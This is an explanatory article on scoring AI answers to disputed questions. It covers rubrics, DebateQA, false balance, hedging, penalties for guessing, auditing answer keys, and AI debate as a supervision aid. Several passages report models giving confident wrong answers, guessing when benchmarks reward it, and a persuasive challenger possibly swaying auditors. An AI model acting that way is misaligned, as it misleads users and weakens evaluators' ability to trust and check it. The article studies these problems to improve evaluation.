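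| Criterion | One-sided answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 1 | 1 |
| Weight | 0 | 2 |
| Confidence | 0 | 0 |
| Claims | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the one-sided answer would mislead a reader, while the vague answer would leave a reader no better informed. The organiser should therefore report the marks for each criterion.

The vague answer would score much higher, 7 out of 8, if the rubric were different in two ways. It would earn 2 marks for confidence if graders treated its refusal to commit as a probability of 0.5. And if graders marked the share of claims that are true, it would get full marks for that because it claims almost nothing.

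An answer that deserves all 8 marks can be just as short:

*It's close, but I'd put the probability at 55% to 60%. A comparison with the neighbouring state found 2% fewer teenagers in work, while a comparison with a group of similar states found no clear difference.*

The cutoffs in the rubric are arbitrary, so the organiser should fix them before seeing any answers. At least two people should grade each answer, since even the HealthBench physicians often disagreed when applying written criteria.

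### DebateQA

*DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addresses two of these concerns. It uses 2,941 debatable questions to test whether an answer covers the main positions and whether it acknowledges that there is a dispute. Each question comes with several *partial answers*, each stating and explaining one point of view.

The researchers collected the questions from two existing datasets and from websites that list debate topics. GPT-4 wrote search queries for each question, and the researchers kept the three to five most relevant documents from web domains they considered trustworthy, such as .gov, .edu and .org. GPT-4 then extracted points of view from those documents and expanded each into an explanation. Three human annotators checked whether each of these partial answers was supported by the documents and addressed the question. The researchers removed the 767 partial answers (about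 7%) that at least two annotators rejected.

The coverage measure, which Xu and colleagues call Perspective Diversity, uses *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text $y$ of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words) that follows a text $x$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right).$$

A model that gives every token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, and perfect prediction gives 1. Xu and colleagues show a small language model the answer under test, ask it to restate the answer, and measure how well it predicts each partial answer. If the answer already contains a point of view, the matching partial answer is easier to predict, so lower scores are better. (Their formula adds up the perplexities, but the published scores are too low to be sums over nearly four partial answers per question. They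 are presumably averages.)

For the other measure, Dispute Awareness, a language model reads the answer and decides whether it acknowledges that the question is debatable. These are the results for six of the 12 systems:

| System | Average length in tokens | Coverage score (lower is better) | Acknowledged the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 434 | 3.07 | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 432 | 3.09 | 94.5% |
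| Gemma 2 9B | 395 | 3.12 | 94.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 199 | 4.63 | 85.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 141 | 5.28 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 72 | 6.56 | 79.2% |

The first version of the paper appeared in August 2024, and all 12 systems are from that year or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. They do show a problem with the coverage measure, which ranks the systems almost exactly as answer length does. No system moves more than one place between the two rankings, and the rank correlation is 0.97. This doesn't prove that the measure rewards padding, because longer answers have room for more points of view, but it leaves little evidence that the measure detects anything length wouldn't.

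Coverage also depends heavily on what the user asks for. When Xu and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the question was debatable and asked for a detailed answer, its score improved from 4.63 to 2.35, better than GPT-4o's score with the basic instructions. Claude could evidently have covered more positions in its original answers.

Xu and colleagues report that the measure's ranking of answers from five models had a correlation of 0.825 with human rankings, compared with 0.706 for a method in which GPT-4o graded the answers. But if people also tend to prefer longer answers, this agreement can't rule out an effect of length.

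The model that checks for acknowledgement of a dispute agreed with human labels at most 80% of the time, so the gap between 94.5% and 95.2% is too small to be meaningful. A worse problem is that every question in the test is debatable, so a system that began every reply with "Experts disagree about this" would get a perfect score, even if it also said this about settled facts such as the boiling point of ethanol. An organiser can fix this by adding settled questions and giving no mark to answers that claim a dispute on them.

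### False balance

*False balance* means presenting positions as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one of them. The vague answer on the minimum wage doesn't do this, because the evidence on that question is close to even. The same wording would be seriously misleading in an answer about whether vaccines cause autism.

A coverage measure can reward false balance because it gives marks for including a position, however weak. Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of how crop circles form, and one of the views is that extraterrestrials leave them. An answer that attributes the circles to human hoaxers and leaves out extraterrestrials would lose marks for coverage.

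Counting positions also works only if someone has divided them up sensibly. DebateQA lists three partial answers to the question of whether birth order influences personality: it has no meaningful effect on the five broad personality traits, firstborns score higher on intelligence, and birth order has no effect on four of those five traits. All three can be true, and two are nearly the same, so an answer could cover them all without mentioning any real disagreement.

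Xu and colleagues warn that readers may take a high coverage score as evidence that all the views are equally valid, and that developers could misuse the other measure to present settled facts as open debates. They also considered a measure of neutrality, which would have favoured answers that treated all sides alike, but dropped it because one side of a debate is often dominant in mainstream society. For a factual question, the weight given to each view should depend on the evidence, and popular opinion may be a poor guide to that.

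Here is one way to include weight in the score. Suppose the evidence supports two positions with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and a grader estimates how much credence each answer conveys for them. The squared distance from section 6 then gives:

| Answer | Positions covered | Credence conveyed | Squared distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents both as equally plausible | 2 of 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.405 |
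| Mentions only the stronger position | 1 of 2 | 1 and 0 | 0.005 |
| Explains both and calls one very unlikely | 2 of 2 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0 |

The organiser needs both measures. Coverage alone can't separate the top and bottom rows, and it ranks the middle row last. Distance alone barely separates the middle row from the bottom one. The grader should estimate the credence an answer conveys rather than count words, because a writer may need half a page to explain why a popular theory is wrong.

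Complete coverage is the right goal when a question asks what sources have reported, as in the item on Mother Teresa's birth date. Having a language model judge the weights is risky, because Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that models that were fairly neutral when answering questions without a consensus tended to take sides as judges.

### Turning words into a probability

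The rubric asks what probability an answer conveys. When an answer contains no number, the organiser can get one in three ways:

- *A fixed table.* The organiser assigns each phrase a range, as the IPCC does with its likelihood terms. This is consistent, but an AI system that hasn't seen the table may mean something else by the word.
- *Readers' estimates.* Several people read the answer, without seeing the reference, and write down the probability they think it conveys. The organiser takes the median. This measures the effect on readers, which is usually what matters.
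- *The system's record.* The organiser checks how often statements with a given wording turn out true on questions with known answers.

Readers' estimates can vary enough to change the score. If five readers interpret "probably" as probabilities ranging from 0.6 to 0.85, the squared distance from a reference of 0.56 ranges from 0.002 to 0.084. An organiser who needs precise scores should also ask the system for a number and check that it matches the prose, because a system that writes "clearly" and then gives 0.6 misleads anyone who reads only the text.

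In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers coded how uncertain each answer sounded. Answers with a hedge such as "I think" or "might" were right 36% of the time, compared with 60% for all other answers. Most readers would probably expect a plain statement from an AI system to be right much more than 60% of the time.

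Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The wording of answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The study used questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how models write about disputed questions, but it gives little reason to trust their wording.

The two raters' agreement on wording was low at first (a kappa of only 0.50), but it reached 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the column again. The definitions put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement. That may be tolerable for trivia, but on a disputed question the grader mainly needs to distinguish "the rise cost jobs" from "the rise likely cost jobs".

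Training may partly explain why models hedge so little. Developers often train them with *reward models*, which score replies by how much people are expected to like them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the five reward models it tested penalised uncertain wording by an average of 9 to 31 percentage points. One scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 24% to 32% of comparisons. A correction proposed in the paper brought the average penalties close to zero.

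### Scoring "I don't know"

Tests can also discourage models from expressing uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, guessing can only raise a model's score. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

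Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A system that is right with probability $p$ expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $t$. At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1, at 0.75 it is 3 and at 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later paper.) Giving 75% credit for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3.

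Kalai and colleagues tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model how much credit it would get for abstaining. With the equivalent of a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better answering "I don't know" to every question. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. Without a stated penalty, this lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

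The method works less well on disputed questions. With a reference of 0.56, a plain "yes" has an expected score of 0.12 if the penalty is 1, and −0.76 if it is 3. At a penalty of 3, abstaining has the highest expected score whenever the reference is between 0.25 and 0.75. A system that estimates 0.56 from both studies would then abstain and get the same score as one that abstains because it has no information about State X. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and abstained is a deliberate simplification.

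Someone who says "I don't know" is describing their own knowledge, and may say it even about a settled fact. "Experts disagree" is a claim about the experts, and it can be false. If a system says experts disagree about ethanol's boiling point, the grader should mark the answer wrong, not treat it as an abstention. If a system says it about the minimum wage, the claim is true, but the reader still doesn't learn which way the evidence leans. The grader should therefore record whether the system claimed a dispute separately from whether it gave an estimate.

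Graders can easily confuse these categories. Sadi and colleagues found that their raters had marked many replies incorrect that only asked for the missing detail, although the study's rules classed such replies as abstentions. In the part of the sample that both raters scored, they had both made this mistake every time, so their high agreement did not reveal the error. The researchers had to change 247 labels.

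Penalties are more useful for the supporting claims in a written answer, because many of those can be looked up. With a penalty of 3, the one-sided answer gains one point for the comparison with the neighbouring state and loses three for "no serious study finds otherwise". The vague answer stays at 0. The penalty also gives a system a good reason to leave out a study it isn't sure exists.

### What developers and governments ask for

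An organiser can take some criteria from the rules developers publish for how their models should handle disputed questions, and from the conditions the US government has set for the models it buys.

In the February 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, which contains its rules for models, OpenAI asks them to describe the significant views on a question, give each attention in proportion to its support or evidence, and state clear conclusions when reliable evidence allows. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants thoughtful answers to sensitive questions that don't promote an agenda, because it considers the free exchange of information necessary for progress. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose.

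These are mostly defaults. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists objectivity among the rules that a user can override and expressing uncertainty among the guidelines, which are weaker still. A user who asks for a speech against the minimum wage wants a one-sided reply, so an organiser should apply the rubric only to neutral questions. Leading questions, such as "Why did the higher minimum wage cost so many teenagers their jobs?", need separate treatment because they assume the disputed fact. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

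Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, object that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one without saying how much worse each is. A model therefore can't work out how sure it should be before answering. The phrase "support or evidence" is also ambiguous, since a popular position can have little evidence behind it.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, much as a civil servant would. Its reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. But Anthropic explicitly rejects false balance. It wants Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear and to state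 only as much confidence as the evidence supports, and it discourages deliberate vagueness.

It is difficult to decide which questions are contested. Anthropic gives the shape of the earth as a clear case and the ethics of abortion as a contested one, but the effect of a minimum wage falls between them. It is an empirical question with mixed evidence, but it is also politically divisive. A cautious model might treat a probability of 0.56 as a political opinion and withhold it. The organiser can check for this by asking similar questions about less political subjects, such as migraine drugs, and comparing how often the model gives an estimate.

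In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful and objective, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires ideological neutrality, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The stated reason is that ideological goals had made AI systems less accurate, for example when an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to get documentation from vendors.

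Critics object that the order takes sides. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Some questions about these concepts are empirical, such as how well tests of unconscious bias predict behaviour. A vendor that fears losing a contract might play down the evidence on one side of such a question, which would conflict with the order's truthfulness requirement. An agency would also need to test the model's answers, because documentation mainly shows what the developer intended.

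The one-sided minimum-wage answer would fail all of these standards because it is overconfident and wrong about the research. The vague answer would probably satisfy the federal order, since it is neutral and acknowledges uncertainty, but it does not meet Anthropic's request to avoid vagueness.

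## Auditing and revising the reference

When a system's answer conflicts with the key, the organiser normally marks it wrong. For a weak system, that is usually fair. Take the key from section 3, which is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and whose errors are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right on 60% of questions, the key is at fault in only about a fifth of their disagreements. If the system is right on 95%, the key is at fault in about three quarters of them:

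$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.15}{0.95 \times 0.15 + 0.05 \times 0.85} \approx 0.77.$$

As systems improve, it becomes more worthwhile to check their "wrong" answers before scoring them.

### Audit-then-score

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, turned this check into a procedure called *audit-then-score*. They developed it for research reports written by AI systems, where a single claim can take an expert hours to verify. For each claim, the key contains a label (supported by the literature, contradicted by it, or inconclusive) and a written reason. The procedure has five steps:

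1. The system under test, called the challenger, labels every claim.
2. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits its own label with evidence and reasons.
3. An auditor compares this case with the reason in the key and accepts the challenge if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The organiser puts the accepted changes into a new version of the key.
5. The organiser scores the challenger against the new version.

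For example, suppose a claim says that every study of State X found fewer teenagers in work after the minimum wage rose. The key labels the claim "supported" and cites the study that compared State X with the neighbouring state. A challenger could submit the other study, which found no clear difference. The auditor would read it and change the label to "contradicted".

### How well experts did as auditors

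To test the procedure, Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory. The students wrote research questions in their own specialities, AI systems answered with long reports, and the students checked a sample of the reports' claims. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these tests by putting an error into a real sentence, for instance by reversing cause and effect or attributing a finding to the wrong source. The rest were narrow statements that they had checked against the cited source.

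Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. They then audited three AI agents in turn, the later ones stronger than the first, without being told how good each one was. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The published breakdown of their decisions matches the first of these audits:

| Expert's first answer | Agent's answer | Expert's answer after the audit | Share of hidden tests |
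|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The experts switched to the agent's answer four times out of five when only the agent was right, and the agent misled them about one time in six when only the expert was right. This suggests they were judging the arguments and not just deferring to the agent.

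But 120 of the 143 hidden tests in the test set contained constructed errors, so an expert who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. The 60.8% therefore shows mainly that experts overlook planted errors when they work alone, and the improvement shows that they recognise many of them once an agent points them out. The experts also reviewed the same claims in every round, and no group reviewed them again without an agent's help, so some of the gain may have come from looking again, as in the Great Barrier Reef study.

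The experiment also doesn't show that auditing can settle a real dispute. The researchers could measure accuracy only because they already knew the answers. If one economist trusts the comparison with the neighbouring state and another trusts the comparison with similar states, an auditor has no hidden error to find and may choose the better-written case. In DeepFact's terms, the right label for "the rise cut teenage employment by more than 1%" would be "inconclusive", and the auditor should reject any challenge that would change it to "supported" or "contradicted".

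Auditing every disagreement may not be necessary. Huang and colleagues replayed the recorded decisions as if the experts had audited only a random part of the disagreements in each round:

| Disagreements audited | Accuracy after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

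Auditing three quarters of the disagreements gave a result within 1.4 points of auditing them all. A stricter rule, which changed the key only if a human and an AI auditor both agreed, raised accuracy slightly in the second round and lowered it slightly in the third.

The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the test set, the initial labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time and the three audits took 34.5%. The number of claims that needed an expert fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and 182 over the three audits. An organiser can therefore audit an answer key three times in about half the expert time it took to label it.

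### The bias from reviewing only disagreements

In 11.2% of the hidden tests, the expert and the first agent agreed on a wrong answer, so there was nothing to challenge. These cases made up more than half of the errors left after the first audit.

Shared errors inflate a system's score, as in section 3, and an audit of disagreements doesn't remove them. Suppose a key is right on 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a system is right on 800, with independent errors:

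| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 680 | 120 |
| System wrong | 170 | 30 |

Before the audit, the system matches the key on 710 of 1,000 questions and scores 71%. A perfect auditor then reviews the 290 disagreements and corrects the key's 120 errors among them. The system now scores 83%, although it is right on only 80%, because its answers still count as correct on the 30 questions where the key has the same wrong answer.

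A second system that is also right on 80% of questions, with errors of its own, would score only 78.2% against this revised key. The first system leads by almost five points only because it had the chance to challenge the key. If the second system also challenges the key and the organiser rescores both, each gets 80.6%. It is therefore fairer to let every system challenge the key before publishing any scores.

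That remedy works less well when the systems share errors, which is likely if they learned from similar text. The organiser should also review a random sample of the answers on which the system and the key agree. If a reviewer checks 100 of the 710 original agreements and finds four wrong, the estimate for all 710 is 28 shared errors, which lowers the system's score from 83% to about 80.2%. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 70.

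Huang and colleagues introduced this bias when they checked their own fact-checking agent on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. The agent matched the answer key on 159 of 188 claims (84.6%), and they reviewed only the other 29. The key's evidence did not support its label for 12 of these. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported, but the cited study had ruled out only common variants of the gene. Experts could decide ten of the remaining 17 claims and sided with the agent on four of those ten. Huang and colleagues applied that rate to all 17 and raised the agent's estimated accuracy to 94.7%.

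This estimate counts all 12 cases with unsuitable evidence in the agent's favour, though a badly supported label can still be correct. It also assumes that the agent was right on all 159 unreviewed claims. Nothing the reviewers found could have lowered the agent's score.

### Repairs to published answer keys

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a test of 2,500 very difficult questions in dozens of subjects. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The test's developers later did their own checks and estimated the error rate at 18%.

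Part of the problem was limited checking. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify its answer fully. Ríos also blames how the developers chose questions, because they wanted a test that leading models would fail. Choosing questions this way favours those with wrong reference answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong reference answers, and the models get 90% of the other 950 right. The models fail 95 of those 950 and nearly all of the 50 faulty questions. If the organiser keeps only the questions the models failed, about a third of the test is faulty.

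In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole test. Subject experts first judged each question and answer, with repeated attempts by several AI models as a cross-check. If a question seemed repairable, two teams of experts separately proposed corrections, and a final group of experts chose between them or combined them. The reviewers approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and labelled 689 "uncertain", noting for each the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it.

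An answer key for disputed questions needs a category like this, because otherwise reviewers have to approve, change or delete every answer. But the 689 also include questions that depend on unstated assumptions and questions that were beyond the reviewers' expertise. An organiser should record these reasons separately, since a better-qualified reviewer could quickly settle the questions that were beyond the first reviewers' expertise, but not the real disputes.

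The revisions raised scores substantially, most of all on questions whose wording or answer had changed:

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

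These four models kept their order on the whole test, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the changed questions. Some of the gains may be artificial, because AI models helped find the faulty questions and could suggest repairs. Zhai and colleagues also work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models they tested, but one of those, Qwen3-Max, gained 8.2 points on the whole test, no more than its rivals typically did.

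In medicine, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, repaired MedCalc-Bench. This test asks a system to read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as one for the severity of pneumonia. Its developers had used GPT-4 to extract the necessary details from the notes and simple programs to calculate the reference answers. The repair had three stages:

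1. Gemini 2.5 Pro examined each of the 1,047 test answers and how the developers had derived it.
2. Five separate runs of the same model recalculated each score without seeing the original answer. The researchers accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed, including when they agreed that the notes contained too little information.
3. Three physicians recalculated 50 scores on which the old and new answers differed most, with one physician per case.

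Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. The physicians agreed with the new answers on 74% of their 50 cases and with the original answers on 20%. The researchers chose cases with especially large disagreements, so neither percentage applies to the whole test. Scoring recent models against the original answers understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 points.

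The need for that correction is clearer than its size. Most of the new answers come from one AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a system that makes the same mistakes would get credit for them. The physicians also reviewed only the cases where Gemini disagreed with the original key, so they would have missed any errors the two shared. The review would have been much more informative if it had included a few dozen randomly chosen cases where the two agreed.

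Sometimes the scoring program is at fault, not the key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports that a program for grading tax calculations deleted decimal points. The reference answer to one question was $259,487, and a model answered $259,487.13. The program treated this as about $26 million and marked it wrong. Fixing the program, without changing the key or the models' answers, raised three models' scores on the 96 questions of this type by more than 80 percentage points each.

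### Helping people judge a challenge

Under audit-then-score, the challenger can write a new argument but the reason in the key is fixed, which a persuasive challenger could exploit. One remedy is to have a second AI system defend the existing answer. Researchers have studied this arrangement, called *debate*, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a claim, questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and judged the claim again. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In the other sessions, a single copy argued for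 one answer, which was wrong half the time.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single adviser. When people started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, about half of them switched. The study's most prominent figure is a 15.2-point advantage for debate among people with mainstream views. This is the difference between their final accuracy with a debate and with a single adviser. Their accuracy rose by only 6.9 points during the debates.

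*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and each person judged only one. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. When groups of people read a debate and cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

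In both studies, people who saw a debate ended up about nine or ten points more accurate than those with one adviser. That gain is useful, but debate is still far from reliable, since people who saw one gave the wrong answer on 30% to 42% of the claims. Earlier results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges reached 84% accuracy when people debated and 74% with one human adviser, but AI debaters did no better than a single AI adviser (78% against 80%). It is also unclear whether debate helps AI auditors. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

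All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have measured the judges' accuracy. The experiments' results support using a debate to expose a misread source or a missing study. On a question that divides informed experts, a debate may show the auditor why they disagree, but the better debater isn't necessarily right.

What auditors see first also affects their judgment. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. They relied too much on an AI assistant when shown its verdict, explanation and confidence. When the assistant was unsure, showing only its search results and evidence helped if it was right and did no harm if it was wrong. This benefit disappeared as people gained practice.

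Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, went further by having a person and an AI system judge independently, with a second person deciding when they disagreed. In all ten datasets tested, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. This method still accepts every answer on which the first person and the AI agree, so it needs the same random checks as any other audit of disagreements.

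An auditor should read the question and the evidence and record a judgment before seeing either label. The organiser can then show both arguments in random order, without revealing which one comes from the key.

### Keeping track of versions

Accepting or rejecting a challenge works for an error, but it is too crude for a dispute. If the reference answer were a plain "yes" or "no", it could flip whenever a more persuasive system came along. The organiser should first work out what kind of challenge it is:

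| What the challenge shows | What the organiser changes | What happens to saved answers |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring program misread an answer | The program | Rescore them |
| The key misreports its own evidence | The reference answer | Rescore them |
| The question has two meanings | The question | Ask every system again |
| New evidence exists | The reference answer, after the panel has made new estimates | Rescore them, and publish both scores |
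| The challenger weighs the same evidence differently | Nothing | Keep the scores and record the challenge |

Suppose a challenger finds a new study like the one in section 5, which moved the economists' logarithmic pool from 0.59 to 0.74. A system that answered 0.6 was closer to the old reference than a system that answered 0.8, but it is further from the new reference. Without the version number, a reader could think the ranking switched because the systems changed. If the study came out after the systems answered, the old version is also a fairer test of how well they judged the evidence they had.

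Huang and colleagues require every published result to name the version of the key. To compare systems over time, an organiser can keep using one frozen version or rescore all saved answers against a newer one. The change log should give the old and new reference answers, the evidence, the reviewer's reason and the date. It should also include rejected challenges, so later reviewers don't repeat the work. Xiao and Cai, for example, recorded a proposed correction that turned out to be a false alarm, and faults for which they found no justified replacement.

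Repairs can introduce new errors. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, created a new scoring fault while fixing an old one and noticed it only when they inspected the raw outputs. Before releasing a version, the organiser should run the scoring program on some answers whose correct scores are known.

Even if each accepted change looks reasonable, a long series of them can pull the key towards the challengers' habits, such as the sources they search or the arguments they favour. The risk grows if AI systems also do the auditing, as Huang and colleagues plan for most future updates. The researchers will keep testing accuracy on the hidden claims, whose answers are known, but this can only catch careless auditing, not drift in the disputed answers. They will also bring experts back once changes exceed 5% of the labels, or about 47 of the 944 claims in the full collection, though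 they give no evidence for that threshold.

To check for drift, the organiser can ask experts who took no part in the audits to judge a random sample of changed and unchanged answers without seeing the key. If they prefer the old version of the changed answers more often than the new one, the organiser should reopen those changes. Huang and colleagues suggest that audits can end when the budget runs out or accuracy on the hidden claims stops improving. For disputed questions, it makes more sense to stop when challenges no longer bring new evidence, and to reopen a question when a relevant study appears.

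## Replacing disputed questions with ones that can be settled

No audit can show whether State X's minimum wage rise reduced teenage employment, because nobody can observe State X in 2025 without the rise. The organiser can instead ask a *checkable question*, one that an event, a measurement or a calculation will settle. The reference answer then no longer depends on a panel, but the new question is never quite the same as the original.

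Suppose State X will raise its minimum wage again in January 2027, from $12 to $13 an hour, while its neighbour makes no change. Two checkable questions could be:

- *An event.* "According to the first annual figures that the statistics office publishes for 2027, will teenage employment in State X have grown at least 1 percentage point less since 2026 than in the neighbouring state?"
- *A study result.* "A research team has registered a plan to estimate the effect of the rise by comparing State X with a group of similar states. Will the main estimate in its first public paper be a fall in teenage employment of more than 1%?"

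The answer to the event question doesn't show what caused the outcome. State X could fall behind because a large employer closed, or keep up because a tourist boom offset job losses from the higher wage. Making the question conditional ("If State X raises the wage, will employment fall?") doesn't fix this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the problem with an election. If a bad economy helps a party win, a bad economy is more likely after its victory, even if the party did no harm.

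The study question covers the effect of the wage but not whether the study's method is sound. An economist who distrusts comparisons with similar states could predict the estimate perfectly and still think it is wrong.

Both questions also need exact rules for deciding the answer. If the office's first figures put the gap at 0.8 points and its revised figures put it at 1.2, "Did State X fall behind by 1 point?" has two answers, so the event question names the first figures. The study question should name the outcome, since a paper may report a dozen estimates. It should also state what happens if the paper never appears. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) used a language model to remove questions with vague rules or hard-to-verify outcomes. It also excluded any question whose outcome was disputed.

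Finally, the organiser needs a simple forecast for comparison. If State X fell behind by that much in six of the past 20 years, someone who knows nothing else can answer 0.3 and expect a Brier score of 0.21 on questions of this kind. A system that scores 0.20 beats the 0.25 expected from always answering 0.5, but improves on the base-rate forecast by only about 5%.

### Forecasts of future events

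The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the largest public test of this kind. The test's main safeguard, according to *ForecastBench* (2024), is that every question is still open when a system submits its forecasts, so the answer can't be in the training data. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Programs generate the other half from data series such as economic statistics and share prices.

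Forecasters join at different times and answer different questions, so the scores need an adjustment for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public code and data, works through it for market questions. The benchmark takes a forecaster's Brier score, subtracts the score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and adds the market's average score over all questions. For the *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, this gives 0.083 − 0.100 + 0.077 = 0.060. The benchmark then converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect:

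$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{0.060}\right) \approx 75.6.$$

These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 0.5 | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, not shown the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
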